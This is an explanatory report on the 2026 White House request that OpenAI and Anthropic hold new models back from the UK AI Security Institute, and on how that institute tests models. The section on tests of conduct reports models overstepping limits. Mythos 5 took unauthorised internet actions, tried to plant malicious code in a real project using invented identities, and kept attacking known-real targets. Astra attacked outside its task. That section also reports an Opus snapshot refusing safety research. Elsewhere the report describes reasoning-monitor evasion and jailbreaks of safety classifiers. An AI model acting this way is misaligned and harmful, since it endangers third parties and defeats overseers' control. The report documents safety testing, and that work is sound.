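# OpenAI and Anthropic between the White House and the UK AI Security Institute, September 2026

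## The companies, the testing bodies and the sequence of events

OpenAI and Anthropic are US companies that build some of the world's most capable AI systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Both had let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, test new models before release. In September 2026 Politico, a US news outlet, reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026) repeated the story the next day. On 11 October the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

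### What the companies release, and to whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at the time of its release, but newer models soon surpass it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and that its successor scored 76.3%. A government that has to wait for a model may end up studying one that the company has already replaced.

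Pre-release testing means that an outside body examines a model before customers can use it. For example, METR, a group of AI safety researchers, had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, with its reasoning visible, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR concluded that the model was probably more capable than any model then available to the public, but probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

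METR was measuring what the model could do. Other testers look at its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring a company uses to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. In Claude Fable 5.1, the version of the model Anthropic sells to the general public, the filter against hacking works in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchange, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. If it is, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

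Anthropic paid outsiders to attack this arrangement. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they did get one by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and having a second, weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic considers this a modest result because it expects weaker models to do about as much on their own.

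Much of the September dispute was about a Mythos model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a neural network), and differ only in their safeguards. The same is true of the previous pair, which Anthropic launched on 9 June with *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and of the later 5.2 pair. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, calls Mythos 5.1 a model designed specifically for cybersecurity and the life sciences. That is not quite right, because the announcement, as quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, says that Anthropic designed the safeguards, rather than the model, for work in those fields.

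The difference in safeguards still matters a great deal to testers, because someone who could test only Fable 5.1 would learn a lot about its filters but little about the hacking ability they block. The filters fire so consistently on hacking tasks that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, the same model built full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, a version with known flaws. Anthropic ran those trials without the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so they do not amount to 245 successful attacks on a real browser.

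Trusted access means releasing a less restricted model only to vetted organisations. Anthropic intended to provide it for Mythos 5.1 through two schemes, a Life Sciences Verification Program and a Cyber Verification Program that was to include the model "in the near future". At launch, only a set of US organisations could use the model directly. However, every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could use Claude Security, a product running on Mythos 5.1 that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches.

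OpenAI does something similar under a single model name. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in a program named Daybreak Access, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. The launch version would review and patch code but refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI planned to loosen those limits through Daybreak over the following weeks, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*.

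Both companies were therefore restricting the hacking abilities of their newest models. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" on its cybersecurity scale, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers but noted that the model was getting closer to the upper one. Each company uses its own scale, so outsiders cannot tell from the ratings alone which model was more dangerous.

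### AISI, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, established AISI in November 2023, the same month Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit. The institute tests the most advanced models to find out what they can do and how people might misuse them. Its director is Henry de Zoete. Stan reports that Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

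It is less clear which department was responsible for the institute in September 2026. Jones describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the government's comment in the same article, on the institute's relations with Anthropic, came from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The science department was probably responsible, because Jones's explicit description is better evidence than the source of a press comment. The Cabinet Office may have commented only because the story was diplomatically awkward, though ministers may instead have moved the institute there.

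Leading developers voluntarily let AISI test their models, but it cannot require a company to provide one. It can point to a company's voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law or court enforces.

The UK AI Security Institute's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body in the US Department of Commerce. CAISI answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

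During the same months, AISI was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse weekly, using tools unavailable to the public. So in 2025 OpenAI was working with the American and British testers at the same time. The US-first review requested by the White House would have had US agencies test a new model before any foreign partner received it.

CAISI's testing also depends on agreements with the companies. In May 2026 the US government announced testing deals with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. A spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which began in 2024, were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intended cooperation and is not normally legally binding.

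Politico reported that the request about Britain came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office, and not from either testing body. ONCD had made a similar request in June 2026, when it and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, another White House office, asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of government-approved partners. That was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

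Nothing in the reporting suggests that ONCD can order a company to do such things. Stan and Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) both describe the September approach as a White House request. Similarly, an executive order that President Trump signed in June promised a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a broader release, and ruled out turning that process into a licensing regime. Later that month, OpenAI executives said no such framework existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

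The government as a whole can issue a binding export control directive, a legal order that restricts which people abroad, or which foreign nationals, may receive a technology. The administration used one against Anthropic's previous generation of models over the summer, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get around the safeguards. Access later resumed. A company considering a request from ONCD in September would have remembered that episode.

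### The order of events

The dates below are mostly firm, although several are the dates of news reports rather than of the decisions they reported. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) dates the launches to 22 September.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic |
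| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations | Axios |
| By 9 September | The Financial Times reports that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI | Jones |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Kelly |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | Stan |
| 25 September | A British official confirms Politico's report to Bloomberg | Stan |
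| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the administration has reversed the request | The Straits Times |

The first date comes from Anthropic's system card and is consistent with Jones, who wrote on 9 September that the release had come the week before. Jones credits the Financial Times with the story about AISI but does not date its article, which must have appeared by 9 September. The launches of 22 September fell on the day Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York. The request became public two days later.

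The evidence for the request is stronger than the evidence for its reversal. A senior administration official spoke to Politico about the policy, and Bloomberg then got confirmation from the British side. The evidence for the reversal comes from the Telegraph. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), published the same day, also drew on the Telegraph. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

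The table cannot show when ONCD made its request, but it may well have been some weeks before 24 September. The official who spoke to Politico described US-first review as the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out", and Politico took Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that the company had so far agreed. If Politico was right, the request (or some earlier version of it) must have reached Anthropic by about 1 September.

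Astra is harder to place in this sequence. Jones reports that AISI tested it the week OpenAI launched it, but does not say whether the testing came before or after the launch on 3 September. US agencies may have already finished with Astra by then, or the request may not yet have reached OpenAI. It is also unclear how the later models fit in. Kelly links the request to the models the companies launched on 22 September, which were already public when Politico's story appeared, whereas Stan describes a request about new models in general.

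## What OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the UK on testing

Four published documents bear on what OpenAI and Anthropic owed AISI in September 2026: a statement from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, the commitments that AI companies made at Seoul in May 2024, and two memoranda of understanding that the UK government signed in 2025, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. None of them contains a promise to give AISI a model before release. The companies had accepted in general terms that governments should have a part in testing frontier models, and since 2024 they had often let AISI test theirs before launch.

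### The Bletchley Park statement, November 2023

The summit at Bletchley Park ended on 2 November 2023 with a session on testing. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union took part, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK government, as chair, issued a summary of the session, *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists participants rather than signatories, so it has little need for a withdrawal clause and doesn't contain one.

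The company leaders and the governments agreed that it was important to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. The companies also accepted a responsibility to design and run their own safety tests. But the text contains no commitment by any company to give a government, including the UK's, access to a model.

Most of the rest concerns what governments will do. They recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models "developed within their countries", working with other governments where appropriate. These evaluations were to take place before and after deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models in the United States, so on this wording the US government is mainly responsible for seeing that outsiders test them, with Britain as a possible partner.

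The arrangement is "without prejudice" to governments' responsibility to protect their own citizens where companies deploy the models. A British official could fairly cite that line as a reason for AISI to test American models used in Britain. But the line only preserves powers a government already has, and AISI had no power to demand a model.

Governments also planned to share their test results with other countries where a company would deploy the model, if they could do so safely. Under the Bletchley plan, a British government that could not get access to a model might still have asked the US for its test results. Joe Biden's administration took part in the summit, but the chair's statement did not oblige his successor to share anything.

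In its press release, the UK government announced only that governments "have a role" in seeing that external testing happens. Its plans for the institute, then named the AI Safety Institute (AISI), were more ambitious. The first milestone was to have tests ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. AISI could meet it only if companies supplied the models.

A few months earlier, in June 2023, Rishi Sunak announced at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give Britain "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes. This is the closest thing to the promise AISI would have needed in September 2026, but the wording is Sunak's rather than the companies', and none of the four later documents repeats it.

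### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The companies made promises of their own at the next summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the sixteen companies that agreed to it. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. The companies call them "voluntary commitments".

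The main commitment was to publish a safety framework, a document in which a company sets out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not do so for a model, it would not develop or deploy it. Outside testing is a smaller part of the commitments. Under Paragraph I, the companies commit to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and they should take account of external evaluations "as appropriate". These could come from, for example, independent third-party evaluators, "their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate".

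The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the US government. The British government had announced the commitments but was not the home government of any of the sixteen companies, since none had its headquarters in Britain. The text does not mention AISI by name.

If AISI counts as one of the "other bodies", its role in the process depends on whether the US government considers the institute appropriate. In September 2026 the US government was asking companies to keep new models from AISI for the time being, so an American company that complied could say it was following the Seoul text exactly.

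One reply is that the paragraph is about whose results a company should consider and introduces its list with "such as", so it gives home governments no veto over other testers. Another is that AISI could qualify as an independent third-party evaluator, in which case Washington's opinion of it would not matter. Anthropic could then have given AISI the model without asking anyone and stayed within the text. This seems the better reading of the grammar, but it helps Britain very little, because it establishes only that a company *may* submit a model to AISI.

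Britain could also argue that Washington had already accepted AISI as an appropriate body. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology, the two governments agreed to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI, including work on measurement and standards, staff exchanges, and a better understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities. That understanding is hard to improve without access to the models. But these commitments are between governments, so a company cannot break them.

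The other references to governments in the Seoul text follow the same pattern. Companies are to define their risk thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", a qualification that the UK government kept in its own press release. They should still share information too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including the home government or a body it appoints. Under paragraph VIII, companies are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models, so a company could apparently comply by saying that outsiders take no part.

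The companies reserved the right to change course, though there is no formal exit clause. They said their approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they would be open about any changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". Of everything the two companies agreed to, this duty to explain is the hardest to reconcile with what Anthropic did in September.

### The memoranda of 2025

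Of the four documents, only the two memoranda are between a company and Britain alone. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, signed both. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which OpenAI (2025) announced on 21 July.

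Both documents are mostly about economic opportunity, as their titles suggest. The Anthropic memorandum covers AI tools for public services, the supply chain for advanced AI, and support for start-ups. Its one sentence on AISI states that Anthropic and the science department "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and work together to reduce those risks.

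Under a short section of OpenAI's memorandum on exchanging technical information, OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand capabilities and risks. This "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI to add joint safety research, work on safeguards and a new programme for sharing technical information.

Anthropic's wording is firmer than OpenAI's, since "will continue" commits Anthropic to carry on with something, while "may include" commits OpenAI to very little. Anthropic was nevertheless the company that held back a model. But it had agreed only to continue a research collaboration, and researchers can collaborate on testing methods or on models that are already on sale. Neither memorandum mentions access before release, how many models AISI should get, or for how long.

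Both memoranda end with the same clause, which describes the memorandum as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". Either side could therefore stop at any time without giving notice.

The last few words of that clause allow for separate contracts between AISI and the companies. A contract that required Anthropic to deliver its models would matter more than everything else discussed here, but it seems unlikely that one existed. A testing contract would more naturally set rules for AISI once it has a model, such as how to store it and whom to tell about the results. And if Anthropic had just broken a binding agreement, the Cabinet Office would probably not have told reporters that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with the company.

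Anthropic has since made at least one further agreement with the science department, but it does not cover testing. Under that agreement, Anthropic will help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant will start by helping people find work and training.

### What AISI received in practice

Testing before release took time to become routine. In April 2024 Politico reported that AISI was still struggling to get most of the leading labs to give it early access to their models. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic launched it in June 2024, and later that year AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

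By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were giving government testers much more than early copies of finished products. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays Anthropic's September 2025 account of its work with these testers. They received systems at several stages of development, in configurations that the public never saw, and internal security information. They tried to get around early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found. OpenAI gave AISI similar access in 2025, when the institute was testing OpenAI's biological safeguards every week.

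The evidence for 2026 is less consistent. The AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic gave AISI the model that month. The Financial Times later described Mythos 5.1 as the first major model a company had kept from AISI before launch, so AISI probably had Mythos Preview before the announcement.

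There is direct evidence that AISI got early access to the next generation of models, though not necessarily much time to examine them. In its launch post for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic wrote that AISI had already made progress towards a general method of defeating the model's safeguards within "a brief initial testing window".

AISI also had Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by August, when it disclosed that agents running on the two models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Its version of Sol had the filters against hacking switched off. It is unclear whether AISI received either model before launch. Ticong points out that Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations too, after a US government review, and AISI was still able to test it. So the restriction on customers does not by itself explain why AISI did not get Mythos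 5.1.

Jones left open whether AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before or after its public release. A UK Cabinet Office spokesperson told the trade publication ITPro that the testing came first, The Next Web reports. It is not entirely clear what "public release" means here, because OpenAI released Astra in stages.

| Model | Launch | Did AISI have it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Yes |
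| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | Yes, jointly with the US institute |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Yes, jointly with the US institute |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Probably |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Yes, for a brief period |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Unclear; AISI had it by August |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | Unclear; AISI had it by August |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No |
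| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Yes, according to the British government |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Unclear |

These are the launches with the clearest evidence, but the two companies also released other models in the same period. The September entries need care. Kelly presents the launch of Opus 5.5 as the second time in a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model. His evidence is the reported White House request, which shows what the government wanted but doesn't establish whether Anthropic submitted that model.

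The reports also differ on what was new about Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times describes it as the first major model that the institute did not evaluate before release. That is hard to reconcile with the complaints of early 2024, when several labs were apparently releasing models the institute had not seen. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, claims only that the institute had never before missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Even that may be too strong for the institute's first months. It is safer to say that Anthropic departed from a practice it had kept up for about two years.

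### Whether anyone broke a promise

Judging by the published texts, Anthropic did not break a promise to Britain by keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but it may have broken its promise at Seoul to explain such changes publicly. The case against OpenAI is weaker, because it apparently let AISI test Astra and is not known to have refused the institute any model in September. What either company could have withheld without breaking a promise depends on whether AISI gets a model late or never gets it.

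Mythos 5.1 is the nearest real example of a model that AISI never receives, although Ticong notes that neither side had disclosed whether British researchers would get it later. Bletchley is little help to Britain here, because it calls for external evaluation before deployment but makes the government where the developer works responsible for it. Anthropic's memorandum helps little more. The company could hardly claim to be continuing its research collaboration with AISI if it stopped supplying models altogether, but one missing model does not end the collaboration, and the Cabinet Office itself said the collaboration was continuing.

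British users were presumably relying on Mythos 5.1 in some form, even if they could not use it directly. Fable 5.1 was on general sale, and Enterprise customers had indirect access to Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security. This weakens a further argument Anthropic could make, that even the Bletchley line about protecting one's own citizens did not apply because Mythos 5.1 was not deployed in Britain.

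Britain has a better argument under the Seoul clause on explaining changes. Anthropic had included early testing by AISI in its model assessments but dropped it for its most capable model, and The Next Web reported that the company had not publicly explained why. A one-sentence reason would have satisfied the clause. Anthropic could reply that one model is not a change of approach. It could also point to its launch announcement, which said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations while the company worked with the US government to widen access. But that passage is about who may use the model, and AISI wanted to test it.

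The Financial Times reports that Anthropic gave comparable US organisations access to Mythos 5.1. This suggests that the nationality of the testers mattered more than the risks of testing. Anthropic might otherwise have reasonably cited caution about outside testing as grounds for holding the model back, since it paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring after the August incident, according to Ticong.

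Outside commentators disagreed about how much the lack of a promise mattered. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and argued that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory, which implies that Britain had nothing to enforce. The Next Web, which collected these reactions, also gave a less alarming interpretation, that withholding one model might be a single decision rather than a policy, since Astra had been tested only days earlier.

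US-first review would be easier for the companies to defend. If American agencies finish their tests and AISI then gets the model before launch, nobody has broken any of the four documents, since none of them sets an order for testing. The references to "home governments" at Seoul and to models "developed within their countries" at Bletchley make it natural for the Americans to go first. Britain could reply that Bletchley also describes governments "working in collaboration", which sounds more like testing side by side, as the two institutes did in 2024. That is a fair reading of the intent, but the wording is qualified by "as appropriate".

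The larger problem with testing second is that AISI might have too little time. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, and AISI's first look at Fable 5 was brief even though it didn't have to wait for US agencies. If those agencies used the full 30 days envisaged in Trump's June executive order and the company kept to its launch date, AISI would receive the model on the same day as everyone else.

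Giving AISI a model only after release would not clearly breach any of these promises. The Bletchley text calls for tests "before and after" deployment, but it doesn't require the same government to do both, so American tests before launch and British tests afterwards would satisfy it. Under the Seoul text, a company must assess the risks before deployment, but it can choose whose results to consider. The memoranda don't specify timing. Only Sunak's phrase "early or priority access" would count against the company, and "priority" might include special access shortly after launch.

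AISI would lose influence. Ticong observes that a later review can still uncover problems, but that the institute would miss the period in which the company can change its safeguards before anyone uses the model. Releasing a model under trusted access also might not help AISI at all. AISI could examine Fable 5.1 much as any customer could, but it needed Anthropic's consent to examine Mythos 5.1 as much after 1 September as before.

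## What the UK institute does with a model before release

AISI said in September 2025 that it tests companies' models to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. A delay harms the second aim more, because British officials can still use a late finding, but it cannot protect a company's first customers.

The stages below come from tests of several different models, and AISI does not necessarily run all of them every time.

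### What AISI receives

AISI often gets much more access than customers, who get the finished product with its safeguards switched on. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute's testers had "helpful-only" models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. They also had prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not yet put into use, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models it uses to watch for such misuse. OpenAI also turned off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts.

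Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then adapt it to stronger defences. Testers could also see the scores that Anthropic's filters gave each attempt.

Real attackers have none of these advantages, as OpenAI acknowledges, so a weakness AISI finds this way may be less dangerous in practice than it looks. But the access saves time, and testers often have little of it. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards ran from May to August 2025, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only "a limited amount of testing time" for part of AISI's work on that model. Apollo Research, an outside group that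 tests models for deception, had three days.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Capability tests measure what a model can do when its safeguards don't interfere. In cybersecurity, AISI uses two main kinds. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to link many such steps.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps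 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI notes that the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network. But performance was still improving when the attempts reached their limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), so the figures may understate what an attacker who used more tokens could do.

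AISI had at least one version of Mythos Preview before the launch. It reports running other tests on a pre-release snapshot, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood also says it had early access. It is less clear how much of the cyber testing took place before 7 April, though some certainly came later. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The April version had failed to finish Cooling Tower.

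In biology, a model's refusals can distort the measurement of what it knows. One of OpenAI's own tests of Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, and OpenAI compares the result with an expert score of 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. A tester with only the ordinary model could not tell whether Astra would score above or below the experts if it answered every question. A helpful-only version would narrow that range, which is why Anthropic says such versions are useful for measuring capabilities as well as for attacking safeguards.

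### Tests of safeguards

The companies' accounts from September 2025 mostly describe this stage. Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to catch attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The testers examined the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release.

They found that some early filters let requests through if they contained a false statement that a human had already reviewed them. They also found a universal jailbreak (a single technique that works for many different harmful requests) that disguised the exchange so the filters missed it. Anthropic patched the first weakness. It restructured its safeguards to address the second instead of blocking only that attack, since others of the same type would presumably have worked too.

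AISI tested OpenAI's prototype in rounds, attacking it again after OpenAI strengthened it, and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and they triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. This testing also continued after release, because OpenAI launched two products while it was under way.

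### Tests of the model's own conduct

AISI also tests whether models cause harm that nobody asked for, by sabotaging their users' work or going beyond their assigned task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, act as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although the Opus snapshot often refused to help with that research.

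In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges when it accidentally discovered the most serious model conduct it has reported. The comparison involved 122 runs across seven models. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

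Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports this in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. For Sol it was one run in 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test, and used invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

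This testing took place more than six weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, to invited organisations only, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) notes. Longer access before the launch might not have helped, because AISI wasn't yet looking for this behaviour.

The test conditions also make the figure of nine in 43 a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI had turned off the filters against hacking and deliberately left internet access on. It had not told the models to stay off outside systems, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete the task without breaking the rules. But the model also misbehaved in other runs, where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

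Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulated repeats of the incident to test the defence that Mythos 5 thought everyone it met was part of the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. When Anthropic restarted the model from the middle or later stages of the original attack, it stopped of its own accord in only 2% of the samples, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). In a separate test, researchers added evidence that the targets were real people, and the model stopped in only 5% of the repeats. AISI likewise found that making it clear to Mythos 5 that its targets were real did not reduce its rate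 of attack.

AISI turned the incident into a simulated test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that AISI ran the test on Astra before OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 37 days after the alarm. Other AI models played the part of the outside world, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.

Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. AISI found that Astra made such attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation, so it might behave better when the targets are real. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the result.

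Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model that had caused the incident, two days before Astra. Jones reported that Anthropic had not submitted it to AISI. So although an Anthropic model had largely inspired AISI's test, the institute ran it on OpenAI's next release but not on Anthropic's.

### The report and the changes before launch

AISI gives its findings to the company, which may publish some of them. OpenAI put a summary of the Astra results in the system card it released on launch day. AISI published its own post and testing report 25 days later, on 28 September. Until then, most outsiders relied on OpenAI's system card to learn what AISI had found.

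How much a company can change before launch depends on the kind of problem found. Filters, account bans and product settings are relatively easy to change. In 2025 OpenAI fixed settings that had let harmful material through without triggering its moderation, and trained some of its classifiers further. Clearer instructions may be another easy fix, at least for tasks like the one in the Astra testing, where they cut the rate of attacks from 12% to 0.4%.

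AISI finds other problems too late for a fix, even when it tests before launch. Its early access to Astra led to a public warning about two abilities that could help a model get past monitors that read its reasoning. AISI found that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. It could also control the content of its written reasoning much better. Both abilities probably come from how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI's own tests also showed that Astra was harder to monitor, but OpenAI released it with extra monitoring and said it was still looking for the causes.

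### What a delay would cost

Suppose a company gives the US government a finished model 30 days before a fixed launch date, the period in Trump's June executive order. Suppose also that AISI can start only when the US agencies have finished, and that the company needs the last week before launch to act on AISI's findings. The length of the US review and the week for fixes are illustrative.

| US review (illustrative) | Days AISI has before launch | Days in which a finding can still lead to a fix |
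|---|---|---|
| None; both test at once | 30 | 23 |
| 1 week | 23 | 16 |
| 2 weeks | 16 | 9 |
| 3 weeks | 9 | 2 |
| 4 weeks | 2 | 0 |

A two-week American review would give AISI about as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1. Three weeks would allow roughly one round of the attack-and-repair cycle that AISI and OpenAI kept up for about three months in 2025. AISI could probably still run its capture-the-flag tasks, which are largely automatic. Safeguard testing would suffer most, since much of its value comes from attacking the safeguards again after they have been repaired. There might not be time for tests of conduct either. AISI couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent (carrying out a task over many steps), and Astra's release isn't known to have been delayed for anyone.

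The company could reduce these problems by moving its launch. If the White House allowed it, the company could also give AISI earlier versions, as Anthropic did with both institutes in 2025, while the Americans examined the final one. A delay matters less when the first release is limited to a few users. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so findings from April and May could still influence what it later sold to everyone.

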